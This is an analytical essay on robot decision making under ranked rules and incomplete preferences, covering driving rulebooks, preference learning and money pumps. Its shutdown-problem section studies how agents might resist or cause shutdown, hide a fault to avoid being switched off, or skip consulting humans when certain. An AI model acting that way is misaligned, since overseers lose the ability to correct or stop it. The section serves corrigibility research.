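Trajectories b, c and d all beat a. Although c and d do worse than a by leaving the lane, their better performance on the blockage rule outweighs this. Neither b nor c is at least as good as the other, because each violates a rule that the other satisfies and they tie on the only rule ranked above those two. So b, c and d remain, with c and d equally good. Adding path length as a fourth, lowest-ranked rule eliminates d. It doesn't separate b from c, even though b is shorter, because a shorter path can't compensate for violating a higher rule.

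Real scores are continuous, so the planner has more options. Suppose the car should keep one metre from the obstacle but has only 0.4 metres if it stays in its lane. Each centimetre it moves across the line adds a centimetre of clearance, so no position from 0 to 60 centimetres across is better than another on both scores. The planner chooses 0 if the lane comes first and 60 if clearance comes first. Censi and colleagues found the same two kinds of behaviour when they ran both orders on their planner. Neither order selects 30 centimetres, so a designer who wants that has to combine the two scores, for instance by adding their squares.

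Censi and colleagues allow this for rules of equal rank. Designers may also rank two unranked rules or add a rule below all the others. Each of these operations preserves every strict preference in the old rulebook. At nuTonomy, developers continued until they had a total order, which the planner used. The production rulebook had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen ordered groups.

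*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses a rulebook of six rules, two of which share a rank and are unranked against a third. The definition of a rulebook uses only strict priority, so rules of equal rank produce exactly the same comparisons as unranked rules until someone combines them. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describe the usual weighted sum as the case where all rules have equal rank, but that is true only after the designer has added the scores using chosen weights.

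### Planning to break the fewest rules

Minimum-violation planning is older than rulebooks. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) deals with a car that can't reach its goal unless it temporarily breaks a rule such as "always stay in the right lane". It turns a prioritised set of safety rules into an automaton with weights that measure how unsafe a run is, and searches for a path by sampling possible motions.

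*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines the violation scores for a ranked list of rules into one integer. It rounds the scores and shifts each into its own block of bits, with the top rule in the highest block. With three bits per rule, a lane score of 2 and a clearance score of 7 become 2 × 8 + 7 = 23, while scores of 3 and 0 become 24. Comparing the integers gives the lexicographic order, so a standard single-objective solver can do the planning. However, the scores have a limited range, and rounding removes small differences between them.

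The trick works when a trajectory's outcome is certain, but it fails when scores are averaged over uncertain outcomes. A 10% chance of a lane score of 1 contributes 0.8 on average, which is less than a certain clearance score of 1. A planner that averaged the integers would therefore take a risk with the lane to improve clearance, a trade the priorities were supposed to forbid.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) instead uses tiers of slack variables, which measure how far a plan exceeds a constraint. The benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026) sorts rules into groups such as safety, road compliance and passenger comfort, and lets the order of the groups change with the situation. To set the order, an algorithm starts from a default and swaps priorities between groups whenever this improves agreement with people's judgements of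 example trajectories.

### When a tiny risk decides everything

The main objection to strict priorities is that the smallest difference in a higher-priority objective overrides any difference in the lower ones. Suppose one route has a collision risk of 10 in a million and takes an hour, and another has a risk of 10.1 in a million and takes ten minutes. A lexicographic robot takes the hour-long route. An engineer who simulated each route a million times would see about ten collisions on either, give or take three, so in practice the choice of route would depend on chance. In a more extreme example from Benavoli and colleagues, a robot whose top priority is "do not kill" might refuse to drive to get a coffee, because driving always carries some chance of killing somebody.

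One of Censi and colleagues' experiments raises the same worry. They fed the planner false data showing that two cars had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were approaching slowly. At 9.5 metres per second and with limited braking, the test car needs about 12.9 metres to stop, so it can't avoid a collision. With a single rule that minimises impact speed, it swerves into the other lane, where it has more room to brake. When a higher-priority rule against collisions for which it would be at fault is added, it stays in its lane and hits the car driving on the wrong side. Taken literally, the second rulebook would allow a collision at any speed in the test car's own lane to avoid a gentle one in the other.

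The simplest remedy is a threshold. The designer counts any collision risk below, say, 10 in a million as zero, and the robot takes the fastest route that meets this standard. The preference remains complete and transitive, since only the score has changed. But the robot will accept any risk up to the threshold to save a second, unless risk is also included as a lower-priority objective. The designer must also choose what the threshold applies to. If it applies to each trip, 100,000 trips at the limit bring one expected collision. And a route just above the limit still ranks below every route under it.

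Another remedy is a tolerance, which treats two risks as tied if they are close. This can destroy transitivity. Take three routes and a tolerance of 1.5 in a million:

| Route | Risk per million | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 30 |
| Q | 2 | 20 |
| R | 3 | 10 |

Q beats P because their risks tie and Q is faster. R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R because their risks differ by 2, so whichever route the robot picks, it prefers another.

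A designer can avoid the circle by measuring the tolerance from the lowest risk available. With all three routes open, the limit is 2.5, which leaves P and Q, and the robot takes Q. If P closes, the limit rises to 3.5 and the robot takes R. Closing a route that the robot wasn't going to use has changed its choice, a weakness shared with minimax regret. If the robot may randomise, it meets the limit of 2.5 on average by tossing a coin between Q and R.

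Of these remedies, setting a threshold for risk and repeating risk on a lower priority level seems the easiest to defend, because the resulting preference is at least consistent. But someone must then name an acceptable risk, and many customers chose strict priorities to avoid doing that.

### The shutdown problem

Strict priority looks more attractive for an instruction such as "stop". In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley uses three theorems to explain why this is hard.

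The first result concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Suppose the agent's preferences are transitive, don't depend on which other options are available, and satisfy a weak form of the independence axiom. Suppose also that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers better chances of what it prefers, and doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. Then it will try to prevent the press if it prefers the button unpressed, and try to cause the press if it prefers the button pressed.

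The second theorem applies the small-improvement test again. If a complete and transitive agent has no preference between a short run and a long one, any improvement to either creates a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in a short run or a long run and prefers more facts to fewer. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so the agent lacks a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to interfere with the button. According to the third theorem, agents patient enough to be useful will sometimes accept worse results now to influence the button later.

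*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes dropping the completeness condition. The agent should have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, where length is the number of steps before shutdown. No improvement to a run, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a run of a different length. "No preference" here means that the agent chooses at random.

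A real agent chooses between lotteries, and resisting shutdown only changes the odds. In Thornley's example, the agent cares only about paperclips:

| Action | Shut down early | Shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90%) | 3 paperclips (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the two actions separately for each trajectory length, and it allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip at both lengths. The argument assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to shift probability among them, just as someone who likes every flavour at an ice cream stall equally won't bribe the seller to rig the prize wheel that picks the flavour.

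This assumption is much stronger than incompleteness. If a set of utility functions represents the agent's incomplete preferences, some of the functions would have to add a large bonus for a long run and others a large penalty. With a bonus of 10 paperclips, resisting scores 10.8 and allowing scores 2.2. With a penalty of 10, resisting scores −7.2 and allowing scores 0.2. Because the functions rank the two actions differently, the actions would be incomparable and the agent might resist at random. Thornley avoids this by requiring independence only between lotteries with the same distribution over lengths.

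The argument also requires that resisting shutdown leave the agent worse off at some length and better off at none. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, since resisting uses time and energy, but describes exceptions. An agent might build a factory on top of the button because the spot is convenient. It might also treat surviving after resistance as evidence of its own power, and so expect ten paperclips in the late column. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little into resisting, which in the example raises its chance of surviving from 10% to only 10.01%.

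To be useful, the agent also has to make investments that pay off only if it keeps running. Thornley adds conditions under which the agent adds up its expected utility for each length of time it might run, ignoring how likely each length is. Earning $1 now then scores 1 + 1 = 2, and investing for $3 later scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Thornley also argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid losing trades by making a plan and sticking to it.

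*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) questions both the problem and this solution. Preferences can depend on requests. For example, a dog would rather eat what it has found, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about human wishes needn't be indifferent to tampering with the button after someone has asked it to stop, so the first theorem may not apply to it. Thornley would reply that nobody knows how to reliably train an agent to care about human wishes in this way.

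Thorstad's other objection concerns performance. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins while choosing at random between short and long runs, and the agents scored close to the maximum for both usefulness and randomness. But the usefulness score compares each run only with the best run of the same length. If pressing a button extends the game and makes many more coins available, these agents still end half their runs early, and there is no upper limit on how many coins they miss. A delivery robot would have a similar problem if a flat battery counted as a shutdown, because it wouldn't take even a minute to recharge.

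### Obedience on a higher level

Benavoli and colleagues keep completeness but give up continuity. In their model, the human either has or hasn't told the robot to shut down, and each of the robot's acts combines a shutdown decision with a way of doing its tasks. They require that the robot never blocks a shutdown the human ordered, that it never causes one the human didn't order, and that preferences about shutdown and about tasks are independent. They derive from the last requirement that utility is the sum of a shutdown term and a task term. The robot can then meet the first two requirements only if the shutdown term depends on the instruction, for example by including a bonus for obeying.

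A bonus for obedience has to exceed whatever the robot could gain by disobeying. If each task can add 1, six tasks outweigh a bonus of 5, and 1,001 tasks outweigh a bonus of 1,000. An infinite bonus would leave the robot unable to tell good work from bad, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2. Benavoli and colleagues therefore put obedience on the first level of a lexicographic utility and the tasks on the second. No number of tasks can then outweigh an instruction, and the robot still picks the best work among obedient acts.

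They also advise against learning the top level from examples. If the data don't record whether the human wanted a shutdown, the robot learns whichever answer is more common and applies it whether or not the human wants one. They would build in the priority and learn only the value of the tasks.

Strict priority is necessary here only if the number of tasks has no limit. For a robot that never handles more than a hundred tasks at a time, a bonus of 101 leads to the same choices, much as packing scores into bits does for rules. The finite bonus also works better under uncertainty. In the model, each act determines whether the robot shuts down. If acts only changed the probability of shutdown, a robot with lexicographic obedience that hadn't been told to stop would put even a tiny reduction in the risk of accidental shutdown ahead of all its work, and might spend all day guarding its power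 cable.

In reply to the general worry about tiny risks, Benavoli and colleagues argue that "shut down when told" is clearer than "do not kill", and that its consequences are manageable if the surroundings are prepared, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. Apart from the axioms they relax, they assume expected utility maximisation and Bayesian reasoning. They also leave out time, which matters for Thornley's second requirement because the robot in their model can disobey an instruction but can't influence whether the human gives one. If being switched off prevents it from working, a robot that always obeys still does better on the second level when the instruction never comes, so it has a reason to hide a fault that would make someone switch it off.

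Thornley's agent has no reason to hide the fault if hiding it puts the agent at any disadvantage. Thornley also doubts that designers can reliably train an aversion to resisting shutdown, since what counts as resistance depends on what people want. Avoiding shutdown counts as resistance if the agent does it by manipulating the user, but not if it does it by satisfying them. Even a weak and patchy aversion would help, though, because it adds to the disadvantage of resisting, and a small disadvantage is enough for Thornley's argument.

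## Learning preferences from people who are unsure or undecided

Even a robot built to prioritize obeying has to learn how much the customer values its tasks. It usually learns this from pairwise choices, in which the customer picks the better of two routes or two recorded runs. People don't always answer consistently, so the robot needs a model of how answers relate to preferences. The usual model assumes that the customer has one utility function and makes random mistakes, so it poorly describes someone who can't compare the options.

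### One utility plus noise

Let u be the customer's utility function. In the version that Benavoli and colleagues use, the customer adds a random error to the utility of each option and picks the option with the higher total. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the customer chooses x over y with probability

Φ( (u(x) − u(y)) / (√2 σ) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The Bradley–Terry model, which is more common in machine learning, replaces Φ with a similar S-shaped curve. In both, the probability is 50% when the utilities are equal and approaches 100% as the gap grows. The learner looks for the function u that makes the recorded answers most likely.

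In this model, inconsistent answers can only mean that two utilities are close. If a customer picks route A half the time and route C the other half, the model assigns the two routes equal utility, whether the customer is indifferent between them or finds them incomparable.

Many datasets don't record hesitation. Benavoli and colleagues point out that annotators who help train language models usually have to pick one of two answers. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers commonly throw away the pairs on which a person couldn't decide.

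One variant lets the customer decline to choose when the two utilities differ by less than σ. This works for options too similar to tell apart, but not for incomparable options, whose differences the customer may see clearly.

### How a consistent person comes to look noisy

Benavoli and colleagues ask what happens when a person with two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, has to choose anyway. They suppose that the person forms a weighted sum wu₁ + (1 − w)u₂ and draws a slightly different w each time. The weights follow a beta distribution with mean t and strength s, and a larger s means less variation. Write d₁ and d₂ for the advantage of x over y on each function. For large s, the person chooses x with a probability of about

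Φ( (td₁ + (1 − t)d₂) / (τ|d₁ − d₂|) ), where τ² = t(1 − t)/s.

This has the same form as the usual model, except that the noise now depends on how much the two functions disagree. Here are three pairs with t = 0.5 and s = 100, so that τ = 0.05:

| x | y | Average gap | Chooses x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (0, 2.5) | 0.25 | 82% |
| (3, 2) | (2.75, 1.75) | 0.25 | 100% |
| (30, 0) | (0, 25) | 2.5 | 82% |

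The first two pairs have the same average gap, but the person reverses nearly one choice in five on the first and never on the second, where both functions favour x. The third pair has ten times the stakes of the first. With ordinary noise, that would make the choice almost certain, but here the reversal rate stays the same because the disagreement between the functions grows with the gap.

Repeated questions could therefore expose a learner's mistake. With the same t and s, a customer who weighs time against risk picks A over C half the time. If A's risk falls from 8 to 7.9, the customer picks the improved A over C 53% of the time and over the old A every time. A model with one utility and constant noise can't fit these choices. It has to give the old A and C the same utility, so it predicts that the customer will pick the improved A equally often over either one.

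The test rules out constant noise, but it doesn't prove incomparability. Someone with a definite exchange rate between speed and safety might make more arithmetic errors when one route is faster and the other is safer. People also remember their earlier answers, so repeated answers aren't independent.

Drago and colleagues cite an experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022) in which participants who could defer a choice were more consistent than those who had to make one. A model with incomplete preferences also explained their behaviour better than the standard model of rational choice.

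### When a machine should ask

Misreading conflict as noise matters most when a machine has to decide whether to consult the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this decision as an assistance game. The robot aims only to maximise the human's utility, which only the human knows. The robot has a proposal x and can carry it out, keep the status quo o, or defer to the human. If it defers, the human either lets it carry out x or switches it off, which keeps o.

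Suppose the delivery robot proposes a shortcut across a market square, and the usual route is worth 0. The robot assigns a 60% probability to the shortcut being worth 10 to the customer and 40% to it being worth −5, because the customer may dislike robots among the stalls. For simplicity, a fallible customer gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, whether the shortcut is worth 10 or −5. The table gives the expected value of each action.

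| Robot's belief | Go ahead | Stay on the route | Ask an infallible customer | Ask a fallible customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of 10, 40% chance of −5 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Certain of 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7 |

A robot that is unsure whether the shortcut is good gains by asking a customer who never errs, because the customer will stop it exactly when the shortcut is bad. If the customer sometimes errs, asking is still worthwhile as long as the customer's error rate is below 25%. A robot that is certain gains nothing by asking, and it loses if the customer ever errs.

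Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that deferring to a rational human is always at least as good as the alternatives. If the human makes mistakes, a robot without uncertainty never defers, and an uncertain robot defers only when it expects the benefit of what it learns to exceed the loss from the human's mistakes. This holds even when the robot's certainty is unjustified. A robot that is certain the value is 10 when it is really −5 also goes ahead without asking the customer, even though asking is most needed then.

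If asking carries a penalty, a robot that is certain won't ask the customer, even if the customer is infallible. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep control shouldn't penalise a robot for sending them questions.

A set of 1,000 simulations tested the theory. Each drew a random utility function, generated 30 noisy choices from it and gave them to a simulated robot. One version of the robot computed only the most plausible utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, and never deferred. Three other versions computed approximate probability distributions over utility functions, and all three deferred in some runs. Their decisions differed little, even though one approximation was much cruder than another.

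The first result was inevitable, since a point estimate leaves no uncertainty and the simulated humans made mistakes. The second is more useful to a designer because it suggests that an approximation that takes little computation is good enough. But the robots were given the correct model of human error, which a real robot wouldn't have.

The guarantee also assumes that human and robot agree about the facts. Garber and colleagues show that it can fail when they do not, an objection that Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge. If the robot has good evidence that the square is empty but the customer thinks it is market day, the robot may expect a well-meant refusal to be wrong and go ahead without asking.

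### Allowing "cannot compare"

When a customer reverses 30% of their forced answers because the options are incomparable, the usual model treats this as a 30% error rate. In the example, that rate is enough to make the robot stop asking, even though the customer has made no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want to let people say that they can't compare two options.

The learner then fits several utility functions at once, treating a clear choice as a sign that the functions agree and a refusal to choose as a sign that they conflict. In one demonstration, 100 choices among sets of options were enough to recover the shape of two hidden functions, up to transformations that preserve each function's ranking. The recovered functions can therefore rank the options but not gambles between them.

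Allowing refusals restores part of the result about deferring. If the human is rational, no other action dominates deferring, whether or not the robot is uncertain. If the human also makes mistakes, a robot without uncertainty again has no reason to defer, and whether an uncertain robot has one depends on the case.

However, an option that is not dominated is not necessarily the best. Suppose the proposal is worth (3, 0) and the status quo (0, 2.5) on the human's two functions. In the model, the human keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better, so deferring yields (0, 2.5) and going ahead yields (3, 0). Neither dominates the other, so the theorem allows the robot to go ahead with something the human would have declined. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot remains undecided in such cases and takes no action, but the designer has to add that rule, which is much like Bewley's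 inertia.

### Beliefs over whole tasks

A robot can be unsure what its task is, as well as how valuable its options are. If someone demonstrating how to set a table puts the plate down before the bowl, the order may matter or may be a coincidence. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) represents this uncertainty as a probability distribution over temporal logic formulas. For example, the robot might give probability 0.7 to "never place the fork, and eventually place the bowl" and 0.3 to the same formula with "no bowl until the plate is down" added.

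There are several ways to say how well a run satisfies such a belief. Shah and colleagues define four criteria:

| Criterion | What the robot maximises |
|---|---|
| Most likely | satisfaction of the single most probable formula |
| Maximum coverage | the number of formulas satisfied |
| Minimum regret | the total probability of the formulas satisfied |
| Chance-constrained | the same total, after dropping the least likely formulas up to a total probability of δ |

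Unlike minimax regret, which guards against the worst formula, the third criterion averages over the formulas. In the table-setting example, each satisfied formula adds its probability to the score and each violated one subtracts it. Placing the bowl alone scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and placing the plate first scores 1, so the robot places the plate first.

The criteria disagree when no run can satisfy every formula. In one of the paper's examples, two formulas with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15 forbid the robot from visiting one corner of a room, and a third, with probability 0.8, requires it to visit that corner. Maximum coverage satisfies the first two, and minimum regret satisfies the third.

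Shah and colleagues recommend minimum regret when the robot has inferred the formulas from demonstrations. This is sound, because the demonstrator had one task in mind and the probabilities describe the robot's uncertainty about that task. They recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts, which is harder to defend. If two cooks disagree about how to set a table, there may be no true formula, and counting formulas is then like a vote in which a cook who writes two similar rules gets two votes.

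To compute a policy, the planner tracks progress on all the formulas together, much as the preference automaton does for Bob's goals in the garden. The final states now have a numerical reward instead of a place in a ranking, so any method for ordinary MDPs can solve the resulting MDP. The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of formulas, but related formulas often share most of their progress. For the two table-setting formulas, five of the twelve possible combinations are reachable.

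The main experiment used a robot arm and eight pieces of tableware, three of which had to be placed in a fixed order because they were stacked. That leaves 6,720 valid orders. The robot had inferred 25 candidate formulas from 30 demonstrations, and the true one was the fourth most likely. Shah and colleagues ran each policy 20 times on the arm and 20,000 times in simulation.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Successes on the arm | Violations in simulation | Different orders in simulation |
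|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 20 of 20 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 20 of 20 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 20 of 20 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 12 of 20 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

Acting on the single best-guess formula failed about half the time because that formula left out one of the ordering rules. Acting on three formulas was almost as safe as acting on 25, even though the true formula wasn't among them. The most cautious policy, however, used less than a third of the valid orders because it also obeyed rules that the demonstrators hadn't intended.

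A robot can remove such imaginary rules by asking the teacher. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), the robot performs the run whose acceptability is most uncertain and asks the teacher to judge it. Regan and Boutilier's questions about rewards have a similar purpose, but here the teacher judges a whole performance.

The two formulas for the bowl illustrate the benefit. When both fit the data, the learning rule favours the stricter one, doubling a formula's likelihood for each extra condition. One demonstration with the plate first therefore raises the probability of the ordering rule from 0.3 to 0.46, and a second raises it to 0.63, even if the order was a coincidence. If the robot instead places the bowl without the plate and asks, either answer nearly rules out one of the formulas.

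In a user study on setting a dinner table, the beliefs the robot learned this way had an average similarity of 0.86 to the true task, where 1 is a perfect match. In simulation, the method did at least as well as learning from demonstrations alone. The model assumes that the teacher's judgements are always correct, and each one has to be "acceptable" or "unacceptable", so a teacher can't indicate that they are undecided about a run.

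### One reward function for each teacher

If conflicting answers come from different people, the learner can model each person's preferences separately. In *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), several teachers compare pairs of short recorded runs, and the system fits a separate reward model to each teacher's answers. It then trains a set of policies for different weightings of the teachers. Whenever new answers change the reward models, the system recalculates the rewards of all stored experience so that the policies don't learn from outdated values.

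Pooling the answers would repeat the usual model's error. If one teacher always prefers the faster run and the other always prefers the one that uses less energy, their answers split evenly, and a single reward model fitted to them rates the runs as equally good.

The main tests used two programmed teachers with conflicting aims on four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, hopping, running and closing a drawer. Policies trained on pooled answers, or on the average of the two learned rewards, made almost no progress. LEMUR came closest to a version that knew the teachers' true rewards. But each teacher's score came from the method's best policy for that teacher. LEMUR had six policies to choose from, while the pooled and averaged baselines had one each, so part of its lead over them comes from offering a choice.

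The comparison with PbMORL, a 2025 method by Mu and colleagues, is fairer because both methods had six policies. One measure was hypervolume, which is larger when a set of policies performs well across many trade-offs. LEMUR's hypervolume was 3.67 million on the hopping task, compared with 2.27 million for PbMORL, but on the other three tasks the difference was within one standard deviation. LEMUR's policies were more evenly spread on all four tasks.

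By default, each teacher answered 3,900 questions. On the running task, 260 were enough for adequate policies, and performance held up reasonably well when 15% of the answers were wrong. Adikari and colleagues also tried human teachers on that task, each of whom gave 200 answers in under half an hour. One preferred fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement, and the system learned a gait between the two. Because the teachers were co-authors, the test shows that the method can work with human answers, but not how it would work with people who don't know the system.

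LEMUR addresses disagreement between people but not conflict within one person. Each teacher still has to choose, and the model assumes a single utility behind the choice. The standard version also requires teachers to make each comparison under a slightly different weighting of the underlying objectives. A programmed teacher can apply these weights exactly, but a person probably can't, for example, give speed a weight of 0.63. The method also worked with ordinary reward models that don't need these instructions.

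Drago and colleagues describe other recent methods that place different demands on the person. PbMORL gives one expert a weighting along with each pair. A 2025 method by Cherukuri and Lala assumes that the expert privately applies an unknown weighting before choosing. None of these methods treats "cannot compare" as an answer in its own right.

### Learning from four possible answers

Drago and colleagues do. Their expert sees two runs and says that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first run's advantage on each. Every answer gets a score:

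- first better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- second better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- equally good: α
- incomparable: γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

The probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its score. The constants α and β describe how readily the expert gives the last two answers, and γ describes how sensitive the expert is to conflict. The difference |δ₁ − δ₂|, which made answers noisier in the formula for forced choices, here makes the expert more likely to say that the runs are incomparable.

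With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the first two pairs from the forced-choice example give these probabilities:

| Pair | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0, 2.5) | 12% | 7% | 15% | 65% |
| (3, 2) and (2.75, 1.75) | 27% | 17% | 35% | 21% |

Fitting such a model is harder than fitting the usual one. "Incomparable" has to be the most likely answer both when the first run is much faster but much riskier and when it is much slower but much safer. Halfway between these extremes, the runs are equal and "equally good" has to be the most likely answer. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with these properties gives a convex fitting problem, so a standard optimiser may stop at a solution that isn't the best. At the best solution, their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of answers N grows. At a solution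 that is only locally best, the bound has an extra term that is proportional to the share of "incomparable" answers and that more data does not remove. They give an algorithm that finds the best solution when there are two objectives.

Even unlimited data can't fully determine the utilities. If the comparisons are varied enough, the answers determine the sum of the utilities, but they determine the size of the conflict only up to an unknown factor, because doubling γ has the same effect as doubling the conflict. With two objectives, the answers also don't show which utility function belongs to which objective. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utility functions fit the answers equally well, because the model uses only the total advantage and its spread across the objectives, and rotating the functions around their average changes neither.

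For two objectives, these ambiguities do limited harm. If the designer sets γ at least as high as its true value, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned utilities is also best for some weighting of the true ones. But a designer who uses the learned utilities may miss some good policies. If γ is ten times too high, sweeping the learned weight from 0 to 1 covers only true weights from 0.45 to 0.55. For the delivery robot, with time and risk as the two disutilities, that sweep would find route B but miss A and C.

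With three objectives, the guarantee is exact only when the weights are nearly equal, and approximate otherwise. With four or more, Drago and colleagues consider the remaining guarantee too weak to be useful, and their model can't meet all its requirements while also ensuring that a run that is better on every objective is more likely to be called "better" than "incomparable".

The result that the answers fix the sum of the utilities is less of a discovery than it seems, because the common unit comes from the model's assumed link between utilities and answers. Multiplying the clinic's function by ten leaves an incomplete preference unchanged, but it changes the answers the model predicts, because a clear preference in the model depends on the plain sum. Drago and colleagues support the assumed link with theorems and an illustrative grid world, not with data from people.

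The model also treats every "incomparable" answer as a sign of conflict. Drago and colleagues recognise that people may give this answer because the question is ambiguous or their information is incomplete, but they leave that case aside. The model would therefore treat a customer who answers "incomparable" because they haven't yet thought about routes A and C as torn between them. An interviewer could offer "I don't know yet" as a fifth answer and return to those pairs later, but the model would need a way to represent that answer.

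## What one utility function can and cannot replace

Using a single utility function would save the work of asking customers about incomparable pairs and then planning with several functions. The argument for settling on one function has three premises, each partly true: that incomplete preferences expose a robot to pointless losses, that every reasonable policy maximises some weighted sum anyway, and that one reward function can express whatever the customer wants.

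### The money pump

Route A⁺ is route A with its risk cut from 8 to 7.9. The customer can't compare either version of A with route C. The robot holds a permit for A⁺, and a broker offers to exchange it for a permit for C, and then to exchange that for a permit for the original A. Neither exchange goes against the customer's preferences, but a robot that makes both has traded A⁺ for a riskier route and got nothing in return. If the two versions differed by a fee instead of risk, the exchanges would have lost the robot's owner money, so philosophers call such a scheme a money pump.

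Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses schemes like this to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness. The main assumption is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. But the robot can refuse either of the broker's exchanges without acting against a preference. Gustafsson accepts this and adds that a cautious agent would refuse the first exchange, because it might lead to A, which is worse than A⁺, and can't lead to anything better than A⁺.

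Gustafsson then builds a scheme that turns this caution against the agent. In a version for the delivery robot, the robot starts with a permit for A and knows in advance that the broker will make up to four offers:

| Offer | If the robot accepts | If the robot refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, for a fee of 1 | offer 2 |
| 2 | A, for a fee of 2 | offer 3 |
| 3 | C, free | offer 4 |
| 4 | C, for a fee of 1 | A, free |

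The fees are too small to make the robot prefer either A or C. At offer 4, it might therefore choose either option. At offer 3, refusing might lead to paying for C and can't lead to anything better than free C, so a cautious robot accepts. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between A for a fee of 2 and free C, and the robot might again choose either. At offer 1, refusing might lead to a fee of 2 for A and can't lead to anything better than A for a fee of 1, so the cautious robot pays 1 for a route that it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

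In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) proposes that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down, which blocks every such scheme. At offer 4, the robot has already turned down free C, so it can't pay for C and keeps A. At offer 2, it has already turned down A at a fee of 1, so it can't pay 2. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to A or C without a fee, so the robot refuses it.

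If the robot's strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming, the rule never requires it to act against a preference. Such a robot gives up an option Y only if it can still reach something that isn't worse than Y. If the rule then forbids X for being worse than Y, the robot's remaining options can't all be worse than X, because by transitivity they would all be worse than Y too.

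Gustafsson's argument depends on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open, so offers the robot has already refused are irrelevant. Thornley's rule violates this principle. If the robot doesn't prefer following its plan to departing from it, Gustafsson finds it hard to see why departing would be irrational.

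A designer can accept this and still use the rule. Departing from the plan may not be irrational, but neither is following it, and the designer decides which the robot does. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, whereas Thornley asks whether capable artificial agents will end up with complete preferences. For Thornley's question, it is enough that an agent can avoid the losses. The controller must remember refused offers, but this adds little to what it already has to remember about its progress on temporal goals.

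### Missed gains and completed preferences

A robot that refuses every exchange that isn't a clear improvement, as Bewley's inertia assumption suggests, avoids losses but can miss gains. If it holds A, it would refuse to exchange A for C, and so could not later exchange C for A⁺. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives the example of two people who choose a pizza together and can each veto a change. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But one vetoes the change from mushroom to anchovy and the other vetoes the change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they keep mushroom. Both would gain from a contract that allows both changes.

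Planning over whole sequences of choices avoids both problems. Under the rule in Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), the agent first finds the plans that are acceptable now, then follows any of these that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that such an agent neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects what happens, provided it knows which choices may come up.

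In a comment on the article, Wentworth objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan. Petersen replied by distinguishing what an agent's preferences permit from what it actually does. If a mule that can't compare hay with water starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but its preferences also permitted it to choose the water.

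Someone who sees only one run can't tell the agent from one with a utility function, but a designer who knows the rule can, because the rule permits several plans and a customer could pick among them. Wentworth thinks the observed behaviour is what matters for the shutdown problem, because an agent that has settled on a plan in which nobody presses the button might defend that plan.

Options that the agent didn't foresee can narrow its later choices further, but Petersen proves a limit on this. If the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups, it can always choose arbitrarily among at least one option from each group. For example, if a robot can't compare clinic deliveries with school deliveries, its earlier choices may rule out all but the best clinic route, but it can still choose to deliver to the school.

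### Every good policy has its weights

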